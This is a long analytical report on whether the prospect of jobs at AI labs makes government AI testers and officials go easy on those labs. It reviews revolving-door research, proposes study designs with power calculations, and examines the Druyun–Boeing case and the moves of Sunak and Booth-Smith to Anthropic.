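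The large effect of doubling the cost of leniency comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of that cost. In the model, the cost rises with the square of leniency, while the benefit rises roughly in proportion to it. Doubling the cost therefore halves the leniency an official chooses, almost regardless of the payroll data. The fall is between 50.0 and 50.4 per cent at all 15 agencies that the researchers list. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) describes this scenario as one in which lenient regulators are twice as likely to be caught. An agency would struggle to double the chance of catching a tester who chose the milder of two defensible wordings.

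Estimates of what these rules would cost companies come from earlier drafts. *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), from Drexel's Gupta Governance Institute, summarises a spring draft which estimated that doubling the restrictions would add about $240 million a year to companies' compliance costs, and that removing them would save companies about $340 million. By July, the draft by Kalmenovitz and colleagues put that saving at $457 million.

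The other estimates also changed a lot between drafts. The number of agencies with bunching went from 13 in the spring to 35 in July and 33 in October. The share of staff who respond went from 32 to 31 to 49 per cent, and the pay they sacrifice went from 5 to 15 to 7.4 per cent. Every draft found bunching, so the basic finding looks solid, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

### Congressional staff after 2007

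Congressional aides also arrange their pay to keep the option of lobbying after they leave. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* studies the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007, which restricts lobbying by aides who earn at least 75 per cent of a member's salary. For a year after leaving, these aides can't lobby the offices they worked for if they were in the House, or any Senate office if they were in the Senate. Members have earned $174,000 since 2009, which puts the threshold at $130,500.

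The threshold had been in the law since 1989, but Congress had done little to enforce it. The 2007 act required officials to notify departing aides that the restriction applied to them, and to publish the details. Wirsching therefore measures the effect of enforcing the rule more than the effect of creating it.

Her data cover 59,471 full-time aides from 2001 to 2016. Before the act, the number of aides changed smoothly around the threshold. After it, there were about 18 per cent more aides just below the threshold than just above it. This gap was larger in the Senate, where the restriction was broader, than in the House. It was also larger among committee staff, whose contacts lobbying firms particularly value, than among members' personal staff.

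Aides can do this because congressional offices set pay flexibly. One senior aide told Wirsching about a colleague who had turned down a raise with the words "I don't want to get this extra lobbying ban."

Some aides even moved from above the threshold to below it, usually without a demotion. They were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to become lobbyists within about a year, compared with an average rate of around 1.5 per cent. In the year they left Congress, those who joined lobbying firms brought their firms an estimated $215,038 in revenue from clients, compared with $98,481 for former aides whom the restriction covered. The advantage mostly disappeared once the one-year restriction ended, which suggests that clients were paying for access to the aides' former colleagues.

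Wirsching is cautious about inferring cause and effect because aides chose to cross the threshold. An aide who had already arranged a lobbying job would have had good reason to accept less pay for her last few months in Congress. The pay cut might then have helped her in the new job, but it wouldn't explain why she got it.

### Bank regulators when enforcement is strict

Evidence from banking suggests the opposite. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used public CVs to trace the careers of federal and state bank regulators. They then compared how many people moved between regulators and private employers with how often regulators took action against banks in each state.

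Liberty Street Economics (2015), the New York Fed's research blog, explains that if banks reward leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should leave for industry when enforcement is strict. If banks instead want people who understand the rules, more people should enter regulation to learn during strict periods, and more should leave for industry. Lucca and colleagues found that both flows rose when enforcement was intense, although the flow out was significantly smaller. They conclude that this is inconsistent with an exchange of favours but fits what they call regulatory schooling, a version of the human-capital hypothesis.

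The study is useful evidence against the idea that strict enforcement keeps regulators from getting jobs in banking. But it can't show how a particular regulator's conduct affected her own prospects, because a strict agency can make all its staff more valuable to employers, as the SEC's crypto cases suggested. It also measures how departures vary with enforcement, whereas testing the future-job incentive requires measuring how enforcement changes when leaving becomes more attractive.

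Strictness that raises a regulator's market value is not necessarily good for the public. According to Liberty Street Economics, regulators may favour complex rules because experience with such rules increases what regulators can later earn.

### Valuing a job and acting on it

Officials who give up pay to avoid a restriction show that they value the outside job, but this alone doesn't show that they decide cases differently. In the formula, bunching is evidence that V is large, while the direction of any effect on conduct depends on the slope of p.

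Two officials who turn down a promotion to stay below the threshold add to the same spike in the salary data, even if the prospect of a company job affects their work in opposite ways. One may soften her reports because she thinks companies will remember her for going easy on them, while the other may work harder because she thinks a record of difficult investigations will get her hired.

The studies contain some hints that the second kind of official exists. The federal employees who bunched earned more promotions and bonuses than their peers, though a lenient agency might also reward lenient staff. Wirsching cites research finding that the prospect of a lobbying job led congressional aides to show off their skills and made their bosses more productive legislators. She doesn't examine whether the aides who avoided the restriction wrote gentler bills.

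Avoiding the threshold also mainly suggests that an official wants to be able to contact her old agency, so it is better evidence for the worry about former officials' contacts than for the worry about leniency in office. An AI policy adviser who might later manage a lab's relations with the government has a reason to avoid the restriction. A model tester who wants to do research at a lab has much less reason, and if she is on the General Schedule she can't reach the threshold anyway, because the schedule's highest base pay is more than $20,000 below it. Salary records could therefore make testers look indifferent to lab jobs even if they often thought about taking one.

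To learn whether officials act on the incentive, a researcher needs to compare their decisions before and after the outside job changes in value, preferably for the same people. Averages for a whole agency can mislead because a change in incentives also changes who works there. Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz found in *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (2026) that performance pay at US financial regulators raised productivity but changed the make-up of the workforce. If a new restriction drives out officials who want industry jobs, the agency could become stricter even if those who stay make the same decisions as before.

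A recent rule change at the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, has the right form for such a study. On 24 September 2026 the agency abolished its requirement that former staff get clearance before taking part in certain matters. The agency's *Rules of Practice* (2026) explains that the requirement duplicated other rules and had made it harder to hire technologists. If the change makes outside jobs more valuable to current staff, a researcher could check whether their decisions become more lenient or stricter.

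## Designing a test for AI bodies

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether the prospect of a lab job changes what AI officials decide, though some recent work comes close. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) treats the outside job as a financial option that a regulator holds while still in office, but it covers regulators in general, and the direct evidence it cites is the payroll study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in 2024 about how AI companies might capture their regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites that work but is about the evidence regulators get from public comments. The Register's *Big AI is subverting regulations just like tobacco and oil firms* describes a study that lists the revolving door among the industry's common tools for shaping policy. That study uses the term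 for moves in both directions, and its list doesn't show whether any official went easy on a company.

There is therefore no direct evidence for or against the claim. To get some, a researcher has to pick a decision to measure and officials to compare, then find enough cases.

### Which decision to measure

| Decision | What leniency would look like | Who holds the records | What the public can see |
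|---|---|---|---|
| Model test report | Milder wording than the results support | The testing body and the lab; security agencies for classified tests | Reports on Chinese models; very little on American ones since June 2026 |
| Time allowed for testing | Stopping early, or accepting late access without complaint | The testing body and the lab | Almost nothing |
| Changes between draft and final report | A worrying finding shrinks or disappears | The testing body, and anyone who commented on the draft | Nothing |
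| Contract award | Generous scoring, or requirements that suit one lab | The buying agency | Usually the winner and the price, seldom the scores |
| Advice on draft rules | A higher threshold or a weaker duty | The agency, the White House or the legislator's office | Companies' comments, if there was a formal consultation |

Test reports are the best place to start, because another expert can look at the same results and decide whether the wording fits them. The reports on Chinese models are detailed enough for this. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026) is 21 pages long and came out in July, more than a month after the reported pause on publishing model reviews. Comparable reports on American models may well exist, since CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised, but a researcher would need permission to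 read them.

Days of testing are easier to count, but the lab limits them by deciding when to hand over the model. The June executive order envisages voluntary access up to 30 days before a wider release, so a tester who spent only five days on a model may have been given only five. A better measure is the share of the planned tests she ran or of the available time she used.

Drafts would show softening most directly, but they are also the hardest records to get, because US freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold internal drafts and advice. A changed sentence is useful only if the researcher knows who changed it. If a tester writes that a model gives "substantial" help with a cyberattack and her director changes that to "some", the tester's hopes of a lab job did not cause the change.

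Contract data are more open, but the public part is the least informative, since a price doesn't show whether an official scored the winner generously. Checking how well a purchase worked has also become harder. The Pentagon stopped issuing public weapons-testing reports in August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

To study advice on rules, a researcher could compare what companies asked for in public comments with what the agency adopted. This works only for decisions that involve a public consultation, and the White House made its biggest AI decisions of 2026 without one. Advisers also exert much of their influence in conversation, which leaves no written record.

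The most practical main measure is therefore how severe a report's wording is, given the test results behind it. The researcher should record testing effort separately, because testing can become more rigorous while the wording becomes milder, or the reverse.

### Which officials to compare

The patent study's comparison of one official's decisions across several firms would suit model testers in one respect. Patent examiners get their applications more or less at random, whereas a testing body presumably assigns work by expertise, so the same biologist may run the biology tests on every lab's models. Her reports on different labs would then cover similar ground. The researcher could estimate:

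L = a + b + βF

L is how lenient a report is, a is how lenient this tester usually is, and b is how lenient other testers usually are with this lab. F is 1 if the tester later joined the lab and 0 if she didn't, so β is the extra leniency toward her later employer.

It is difficult to link findings to individual officials because a team produces each report. The researcher needs internal task lists that show who ran each test and drafted each finding. The researcher also needs records of recusals, in which an official steps back from a decision because of a conflict of interest. Financial News (2026) reported in September that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who became a director of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, had agreed to step back from government work related to OpenAI, including evaluations of its models. If officials who are close to joining a lab stop working on its models,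 the data will not include the decisions most likely to show leniency.

Comparing people who leave for labs with people who stay requires career records. Kalmenovitz and colleagues showed that a persistent researcher can get federal payroll data, but those data end when someone leaves government, so the researcher would have to add later jobs from public CVs. Scholars of Japan's revolving door have a dataset of such hires, Amakudata, cited in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025). Someone could build an equivalent for AI.

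There may be few stayers to compare with the testers who leave. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that testing experts could easily make more money in the private sector, and that he wanted an organisation that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. If most testers plan to leave after a few years, the ones who stay will be unusual. Comparing those who join labs with those who leave for universities doesn't fully solve the problem, because some who went to universities may have wanted a lab job and failed to get one.

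Officials who applied to a lab would make a better test group than only those who were hired. An unsuccessful applicant wanted the job as much as a successful one, and including both means the lab's hiring choices don't affect who is in the group. A researcher could compare all the applicants with colleagues who didn't apply. Labs hold the application records and have little reason to share them, so the most realistic source is the officials themselves.

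The remaining option is to compare the same officials before and after an event that changes what a lab job is worth. Several events from the past two years might work, though some are much better than others.

Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's postponement could be used to test whether the prospect of a lab job affects government testers' reports. From November 2026 Anthropic staff could sell some of their shares on the open market, while OpenAI staff still had to wait. Neither company chose its timing to suit the testers. If testers respond to the value of a job and believe that labs reward mild reports, their wording should have softened on Anthropic's models relative to OpenAI's. The comparison is limited because Anthropic had announced its plans in June, which gave testers months to adjust, and because each lab releases only a few major models a year.

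A hiring surge would affect several labs at once, so comparing labs would not reveal its effect. The researcher could instead compare officials whose skills the labs suddenly wanted with colleagues whose skills they didn't. Archived job advertisements would show when demand rose.

Job insecurity in government also makes a lab offer more attractive. In February 2025, when staff at the US AI Safety Institute feared deep cuts, Fortune (2025) considered what gutting the institute would mean. This event is hard to use as a test because the same administration was also turning against much of the institute's safety work. Testers who became milder that spring may have been trying to keep their government jobs rather than to win a lab offer.

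A break between a lab and the government has the same flaw, but worse, because it changes the value of working at the lab and what an official's superiors want to hear about it at the same time.

### How many decisions a study needs

Suppose testers reach a favourable finding 60 per cent of the time when they have no lab job in prospect, and 69 per cent of the time when they do. That is a relative increase of 15 per cent, about what Tabakovic and Wollmann found for patent examiners. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is:

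n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. A researcher who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm sets z₁ at 1.96, and one who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (80 per cent power) sets z₂ at 0.84. The result is:

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.214) ÷ 0.0081 ≈ 440

So the study needs about 880 decisions. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Its first agreements with labs date from August 2024, so it has completed roughly two evaluations a month. At that pace, 880 would take more than 36 years. Even if UK AISI had completed twice as many, pooling the two would give only about 120.

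With 20 reports in each group, a study would have about a 9 per cent chance of detecting the nine-point difference. Leniency would have to raise the rate of favourable findings from 60 to about 94 per cent for the study to have 80 per cent power. The difference in the sample would have to be around 30 points to be statistically significant, more than three times the true difference, so a study this size that found leniency would almost certainly overstate it.

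The public record is even smaller. It includes two evaluations of DeepSeek models, which the Office of Senator Budd cites, along with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, two assessments of GLM models, and a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. All of these models are Chinese, so the evaluations can serve only as one side of a comparison.

Repeated decisions by the same people make matters worse. A tester who is mild in one report tends to be mild in the next, so her second report adds less information than a report by someone new. If k officials make m decisions each, their decisions are worth only this many independent ones:

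km ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose the correlation ρ between two decisions by the same official is 0.2, an invented but plausible value, and each group contains ten officials who make 44 decisions each. The group's 440 decisions then provide about as much information as 46 independent ones. Waiting for more reports barely helps, because ten officials can never provide more information than 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 independent decisions. A study of this kind needs more than 88 officials in each group.

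Splitting reports into separate findings doesn't solve this, because the findings in a report all describe one model and the same team probably edited them. Twenty-two reports with 20 findings each would therefore not supply the 440 independent decisions needed.

Comparing how one official treats different labs removes part of the problem, because her usual leniency applies to all of them. But that design relies on cases where a tester reported on a lab and later joined it. The patent study's main result seems to rest on fewer than 200 comparable decisions out of about a million. A set of 40 evaluations might include two or three such cases.

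### Political direction

Even with enough reports, 2026 would be a poor year to study, because political leaders intervened so often and so forcefully that their decisions could hide any effect of career motives.

In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he took charge of CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna likewise wrote to the Commerce Secretary that many believed hostility to Burns's former employer was behind the removal (Khanna (2026)). The Commerce Department says its officials chose Chris Fall for the post while Burns was still being onboarded, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell (2026)). The accounts differ on whether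 Burns had started, and the department's version doesn't explain why it changed its choice.

The case is about a past job, so it isn't evidence for or against the future-job incentive, but it could distort a study of that incentive. Any tester who believed the reports would have learned that a connection with Anthropic was dangerous. In the earlier formula, her superiors' approval is part of B, the value to her of doing her current job well. Being lenient toward Anthropic would now lower B more than before, whatever it did for her chance of a job there. She might badly want to work at Anthropic and still write about it harshly, and a researcher who found no leniency would wrongly conclude that the prospect of a job there had no influence on her.

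The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would distort contract data in a similar way. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring AI contracts to allow all lawful uses, according to a guest on Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and within hours of Anthropic losing its role, OpenAI announced that it would take over, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026).

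About two months later, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Purchasing records for those months could therefore show officials moving away from Anthropic and then back, even if where they hoped to work had not changed. If one of them later joined OpenAI, the February decisions would look like favours to a future employer.

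The June export-control order is even harder to classify. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* quotes a Wall Street Journal reporter who called it the first known case of the government essentially telling a leading AI company that its models weren't safe for the public. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the episode largely to personality clashes, although a White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied". Commerce lifted the controls after about two weeks.

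According to Mitchell in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, Anthropic said at the time that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, testers in the Commerce Department thought well of the safeguards while their own secretary was restricting the models. A researcher would record the department as strict based on its final decision but favourable based on the testers' view. That view is public only because Anthropic, which benefited from it, repeated it. A study that relied on findings released by labs would make testers look more lenient than they are.

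Part of the remedy is to record who made each decision and who could overrule them. That won't always be possible among the most senior officials. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raising concerns about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector, chief of staff Susie Wiles helping reopen contact with the company, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross clashing with Bessent. Nobody could confidently say whose career hopes, if anyone's, shaped the result.

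A better remedy for testers is to compare those who worked under the same leaders at the same time. An instruction to be tough on Anthropic reaches both the testers who want a lab job and those who don't. If the two groups word similar results differently, the instruction can't explain the difference.

Politics also complicates the comparison between American and Chinese models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's official duties, which include both looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems and protecting American technology from burdensome regulation abroad. Testers with that mandate might write more harshly about Chinese models even if no American lab ever hired anyone from government.

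CAISI's mandate also shifts. Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and Khanna complains in his letter that it has since stopped publishing those results. A fair comparison should use only tests that the centre runs on both groups, such as how easily a user can get past a model's safeguards.

### Shared beliefs, access and selection

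Some officials may go easy on labs because they sincerely share the labs' view of AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024 and finds that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. It examines how their accounts of AI's effects supported some forms of regulation and made others look unreasonable. An aide who sat through those hearings could have adopted the industry's view without ever wanting to work for a technology company.

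People with similar views also tend to hire one another. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes records showing that Jason Matheny, a White House official who had founded a Georgetown University research centre, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from the same centre to help with AI policy. The newspaper reports that both had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some people call this a conflict of interest. But the same facts would fit a small field in which most experts already knew each other.

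To separate beliefs from ambition, a researcher could ask officials for their views on AI risk when they start the job, before they have tested anything. If shared beliefs explain an official's mild wording, it should be about as mild in her first year as in her last. If the prospect of a lab job explains it, her wording should change when such a job becomes more valuable or when she starts looking for one. Views can drift during a career, so sudden changes are the most informative.

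Dependence on labs for access is harder to isolate because every tester faces it. Labs share unreleased models and, as NIST notes, often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which testers couldn't get any other way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that information gaps between industry and regulators make AI especially prone to capture.

A researcher can still compare colleagues in the same office. Fear of losing access should soften every report, including those by staff who plan to retire from government, while the future-job incentive should mostly affect reports by staff who want to leave for a lab. Open-weight models offer another check. Anyone can download and run them, so testers don't need a lab's permission, and mild wording about an American lab's open-weight model would be harder to attribute to fear of losing access. That fear could still play a part, because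 an annoyed lab could withhold its next closed model.

Finally, a lab may hire people who already agreed with it. A tester's cautious, sympathetic reports could persuade its recruiters that she would fit in well, even if she never wrote them with the job in mind. This explains why the lab's later employees look lenient as a group, but it doesn't predict that rejected applicants would also have been lenient, or that either group would soften as their applications approached. Those two patterns would be much stronger evidence that the prospect of a job influenced testers than a list of lenient people who got hired.

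### What a few cases can show

A survey experiment gets around the shortage of reports by using invented cases. Officials read a short description of a test result, such as a model giving useful help with a dangerous procedure in three of twenty attempts, and choose how to word the finding. The researcher varies only the developer, which in a random half of the cases is a company that often recruits from government and in the other half is one that would never hire them. Because the versions are assigned at random, officials' existing beliefs can't explain a difference in wording between the two.

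This design needs far fewer people than a study of real reports because each official judges both kinds of case. With the same rates and correlation of 0.2, about 71 officials judging ten cases each would give 80 per cent power. One testing body might struggle to supply that many volunteers, but several together could.

The experiment's weakness is that nothing is at stake. Officials who guess its purpose will also be careful to look impartial, so the researcher should vary several other details and not mention jobs in the instructions. More lenient answers would show that the prospect of a lab job can influence judgement, but not how often it does so at work.

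The same method could help measure the slope of p, on which the whole prediction depends. Lab recruiters would choose between invented candidates who differ only in whether their past reports were blunt or mild. Officials would guess which candidate the recruiters preferred, because officials would be swayed by what they expect recruiters to want. The officials' guesses are probably more trustworthy than the recruiters' choices, since recruiters might give the answer that makes their company look good.

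Blind second scoring uses real reports. Someone removes the names of the lab and the model from the raw results, and a second team writes its own summary from them. Independent raters then score both summaries for severity. Suppose, using invented scores out of five, that the original summaries average 2.6 for American models and 3.0 for Chinese ones, while the second team's summaries average 3.1 for both. The original testers were 0.5 points milder than the second team on American models and 0.1 points milder on Chinese ones, a difference of 0.4 points that needs explaining.

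Even eight reports could be informative, but only if the pattern were very consistent. Suppose four concern labs that might hire the testers and four concern developers that wouldn't. If the type of developer made no difference, the four most softened reports would all concern possible employers only once in 70 times, or 1.4 per cent, because there are 70 ways to choose four reports out of eight.

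The second team needs security clearance for unreleased models, and it shouldn't share the original team's hopes of a lab job. Evaluators from other agencies already take part in some of CAISI's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, so some suitable people have access. Private evaluators are riskier. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) points out that AI safety claims still rely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select, and a vendor that wants more work has its own reason to be lenient. Another option is a joint test like the one CAISI and UK AISI ran on Kimi K3 in July. If they tested an American model together, each could write its conclusions before seeing the other's, although a shared wish to work at labs would soften both.

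Drafts could become useful evidence if agencies kept every version, logged who made each change, and released the file after perhaps five years. By then most security concerns would have faded and the officials' next jobs would be known. But officials who know that outsiders will read their drafts may leave awkward findings out of the first version. Agencies should therefore also save the raw test results automatically, before anyone writes about them.

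Exit interviews cost little and could start immediately. An interviewer can ask a departing official when she first thought about leaving, when a lab first contacted her and when she applied. A researcher can then compare her reports from before and after each date. Asking her directly whether she went easy on her new employer is unlikely to get a useful answer, since she may not know. The agency should interview everyone who leaves, including people bound for universities, to provide a comparison group.

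Getting candid answers is difficult at a body this small. The two former officials who told the Associated Press about the centre's new reporting line asked for anonymity to protect staff who still worked there, according to ABC News. An outside organisation should conduct the interviews and release only combined results.

### Reading a null result

Suppose a study of 40 reports finds that testers with and without lab prospects reach favourable findings equally often, 60 per cent of the time. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about plus or minus 30 percentage points. Lab prospects could still make testers much more lenient, much stricter or no different, so the result should hardly change anyone's mind.

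The same finding from 440 independent decisions in each group would be much stronger evidence. Its margin of error would be about 6.5 points, small enough to rule out an effect as large as the one in the patent study, but not a difference of three or four points. Researchers should state beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, because otherwise each side can choose its own threshold after seeing the results.

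Even a large study could find no difference when the prospect of a lab job was influencing officials. Opposite effects on testers and managers might cancel out, or testers might go easy on every lab. A null result could also mean that existing recusal rules had prevented leniency, which would be a reason to keep them.

A null result for one kind of official also shouldn't settle the matter for others. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) argue in *Leave the Door Open?* that the revolving-door debate remains largely binary and treats very different moves as a single practice. If CAISI's testers were found to word their reports fairly, that would be good evidence about how testers write reports, but almost no evidence about a White House adviser who helps decide whether a lab can release its model this month.

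## Judging a single move from office to a lab

Most accusations about the revolving door concern one person who has just changed jobs, and a statistical study can't show whether that person was lenient. An investigator has to work from the individual record, which may include emails, meeting logs, staff advice, and statements from the official and the new employer. In at least one case, that record was enough to prove a link between the new job and the official's conduct.

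### Darleen Druyun and Boeing

Darleen Druyun was the US Air Force's most senior career procurement official until late 2002. That autumn she negotiated a job with Boeing through its chief financial officer, Michael Sears, while overseeing a plan to lease 100 tanker aircraft from the company. Boeing paid her $250,000 a year plus a $50,000 signing bonus, more than double her government pay, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

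The evidence came out in stages. Corruption Tracker's *The Boeing tanker case* reports that a Senate inquiry led by John McCain uncovered emails between Druyun and Boeing executives. In April 2004 she pleaded guilty to a conspiracy charge for negotiating a job with Boeing while she was an Air Force acquisition official, according to Jablonski's *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*. The law she broke bars officials from working on matters that affect a company while they are negotiating a job with it. Prosecutors don't have to show that the company got a better deal, and at that point Druyun denied that Boeing had.

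She changed her story after failing a polygraph test in July. According to Government Executive's *Path to Perdition* (2004), she then admitted favouring Boeing in four negotiations since 2000 and altering a notebook to support her earlier denials. She had agreed to pay more for the tankers than she thought appropriate, and she called the deal a "parting gift" to Boeing. She had also given the company a European competitor's confidential prices. In October a judge sentenced her to nine months in prison.

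This was enough to prove leniency because Druyun herself supplied the comparison that is usually missing. She agreed to a higher price than the one she thought was right, and said she did it to please her future employer. The dates of the job talks fit her account.

Her other admissions are weaker evidence about the future-job incentive. Boeing had also hired her daughter and her future son-in-law, and the earliest favour came about two years before she negotiated her own job. She may have been grateful to the company for hiring them.

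An investigator who had closed the case in May 2004 would have known about the job talks and the guilty plea but would have had no proof of a favour. The official's colleagues would not have helped the investigator find it. Government Executive's *Air Force acquisition chief won support of ex-colleagues before sentencing* (2004) describes the glowing letters they wrote on her behalf, which went to the court before she publicly confessed. People who work alongside a biased official may honestly see nothing wrong.

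Overturning a contract takes less evidence than proving that an official did a favour. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, also hears protests from companies that lose contracts. Gordon (2005), in *Air Force Procurement*, told a Senate subcommittee that after the confession the GAO upheld protests over two programmes, for a small bomb and for new electronics on C-130 transport aircraft. In the C-130 case, a contracting officer had told evaluators to destroy parts of their records, and the GAO could no longer work out which bid should have won.

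In the bomb case, the Air Force argued that Druyun had not played a significant role in changing the requirements. The GAO found that she had. It upheld the protest by the losing company, Lockheed Martin, because the Air Force had the burden of showing that her bias did no harm and had failed to do so.

In a later GAO case, *Northrop Grumman Systems Corporation--Mission Systems*, a government employee had written specifications for a Navy contract while negotiating a job with the firm that went on to win it. The GAO upheld the protest without a confession, because the Navy hadn't reasonably considered the conflict's possible effects. That is a sensible standard for deciding whether to rerun a competition, but the ruling doesn't show that the employee favoured anyone.

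A large settlement doesn't show the size of a favour either. Boeing agreed to pay $565 million to end its civil liability over Druyun, but the payment also covered separate disputes about rocket launches and NASA contracts, according to the Department of Justice.

### Five questions about a move

The Druyun case suggests what an investigator should try to find out about anyone who goes from government to a lab.

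1. When did contact begin? The relevant date is the first approach by either side, which may be months before the announcement. An official can hope for a job before anyone contacts her, but a favour during job talks is much easier to connect to the job.
2. What did the official decide about the company before and after that date? The investigator should also look at decisions about its rivals, and keep decisions about one company apart from policies for the whole sector.
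3. Did any of those decisions depart from staff advice or from earlier practice? Officials often overrule their staff for good reasons, so the investigator needs to read the reasons they gave at the time.
4. Did the official step back, and from what? A recusal that starts when the company announces the hire comes too late to cover the job talks. One that covers only the future employer still lets the official make decisions about its competitors.
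5. Who else could have decided it? If a minister, a board and a legal team all had to agree, one person's hopes probably mattered less, although a trusted adviser can steer people who formally outrank her.

The investigator should write down who supplied each answer. An email from the time is better evidence than an official's later recollection, and both are better than a company's press release about its new executive.

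An official's move to a lab is weak evidence that she went easy on it in office. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that 10 per cent of officials in a certain kind of post go easy on a lab because they want to work there. If 30 per cent of those officials later join a lab, compared with 20 per cent of the others, then learning that an official joined one raises the chance that she was lenient from 10 to about 14 per cent. Suppose an investigator also finds that she overruled her staff in the lab's favour while discussing a job with it. If 40 per cent of the lenient officials who joined labs did this, but only 4 per cent of the others who joined, the chance rises to about 63 per cent.

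### Rishi Sunak and Liam Booth-Smith

Rishi Sunak left office as British prime minister in July 2024 and became a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic the following year. At the time, former ministers had to ask the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) for advice before taking an outside job. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025), published in October as the government was closing the committee, is the fullest public account of the move.

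One of ACOBA's tests was whether a job could reasonably be seen as a reward for the applicant's actions in office, and it concluded that Sunak's job could not. He had met Anthropic once, at a round-table in May 2023, although he might also have come across its staff at large events such as the AI Safety Summit that November. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic. The government's agreements with the company all came after he left office. ACOBA also wrote that there was "no suggestion" he had acted in office in expectation of the job.

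These are good reasons to think that Anthropic wasn't repaying a particular favour, but they are less useful for judging whether the prospect of a technology job affected Sunak's policies. He was the driving force behind the summit, launched what became UK AISI, and led a government that published a "pro-innovation" white paper on AI regulation. ACOBA acknowledged that some of his initiatives could be seen as benefiting a company like Anthropic. But it based its conclusion on the fact that he had made no decisions specific to Anthropic, so a prime minister who had been lenient to the whole industry could have passed.

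An innocent person can also fail the reward test. If a minister approves a company's contract on the unanimous advice of civil servants and joins the company two years later, the job might look like a reward even if she wasn't thinking of working there when she approved the contract.

On the first of the five questions, Sunak told ACOBA that Anthropic contacted him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition in November 2024. If that is right, no approach from the company could have influenced him as prime minister. Sunak is the only source for this timing in the letter, as neither Anthropic nor the Cabinet Office confirms it there. The Cabinet Office did confirm that he had no one-to-one meetings with Anthropic and made no decisions specific to it. ACOBA doesn't describe searching emails or the advice he received in office.

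Sunak says his 14 years in finance and his understanding of geopolitics made him a natural fit for the job. He compared the work to running an internal think tank and said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he set up with his wife. Donating the pay weakens the financial motive, though he could still value the influence. A former prime minister also has plenty of other offers, so he would have had little reason to fear offending one lab.

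ACOBA attached five conditions. Sunak must never use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after he left, he also could not lobby the government for Anthropic, advise the company on government bids or contracts, initiate contact with the government on its behalf, or advise the company on subjects that conflicted with his time as prime minister. Those four limits ended in July 2026. Anthropic promised in writing to respect them. The five conditions may prevent Sunak from exploiting his contacts and knowledge, but they all concern what he does after leaving office, so they can't reveal or undo anything he did as prime minister.

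Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff in Downing Street, had gone through the same process a few months earlier for a full-time job in Anthropic's external affairs team. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his appointment describes the risk that it could look like a reward as "limited", whereas the committee ruled out that reading for Sunak. It is odd that Booth-Smith got the less emphatic clearance, because he had no power to make contractual or commercial decisions, while the prime minister had authority over the whole government. ACOBA doesn't explain the difference, which may only be a matter of drafting.

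The evidence on how Booth-Smith got the job is slightly better. He told ACOBA he had applied for an advertised post, and the Cabinet Office said the open advertisement and fair competition reduced the risk. An advertised job is harder to promise someone in advance, but advertising doesn't rule out the incentive, since a person can spend years hoping such a job will come up.

Booth-Smith's letter describes the May 2023 meeting as one with the heads of three companies: OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Sunak's letter calls it a round table with leading business people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Booth-Smith attended as an observer and told ACOBA that he didn't speak. The meeting was more exclusive than a reader of Sunak's letter would guess, though it doesn't suggest a favour.

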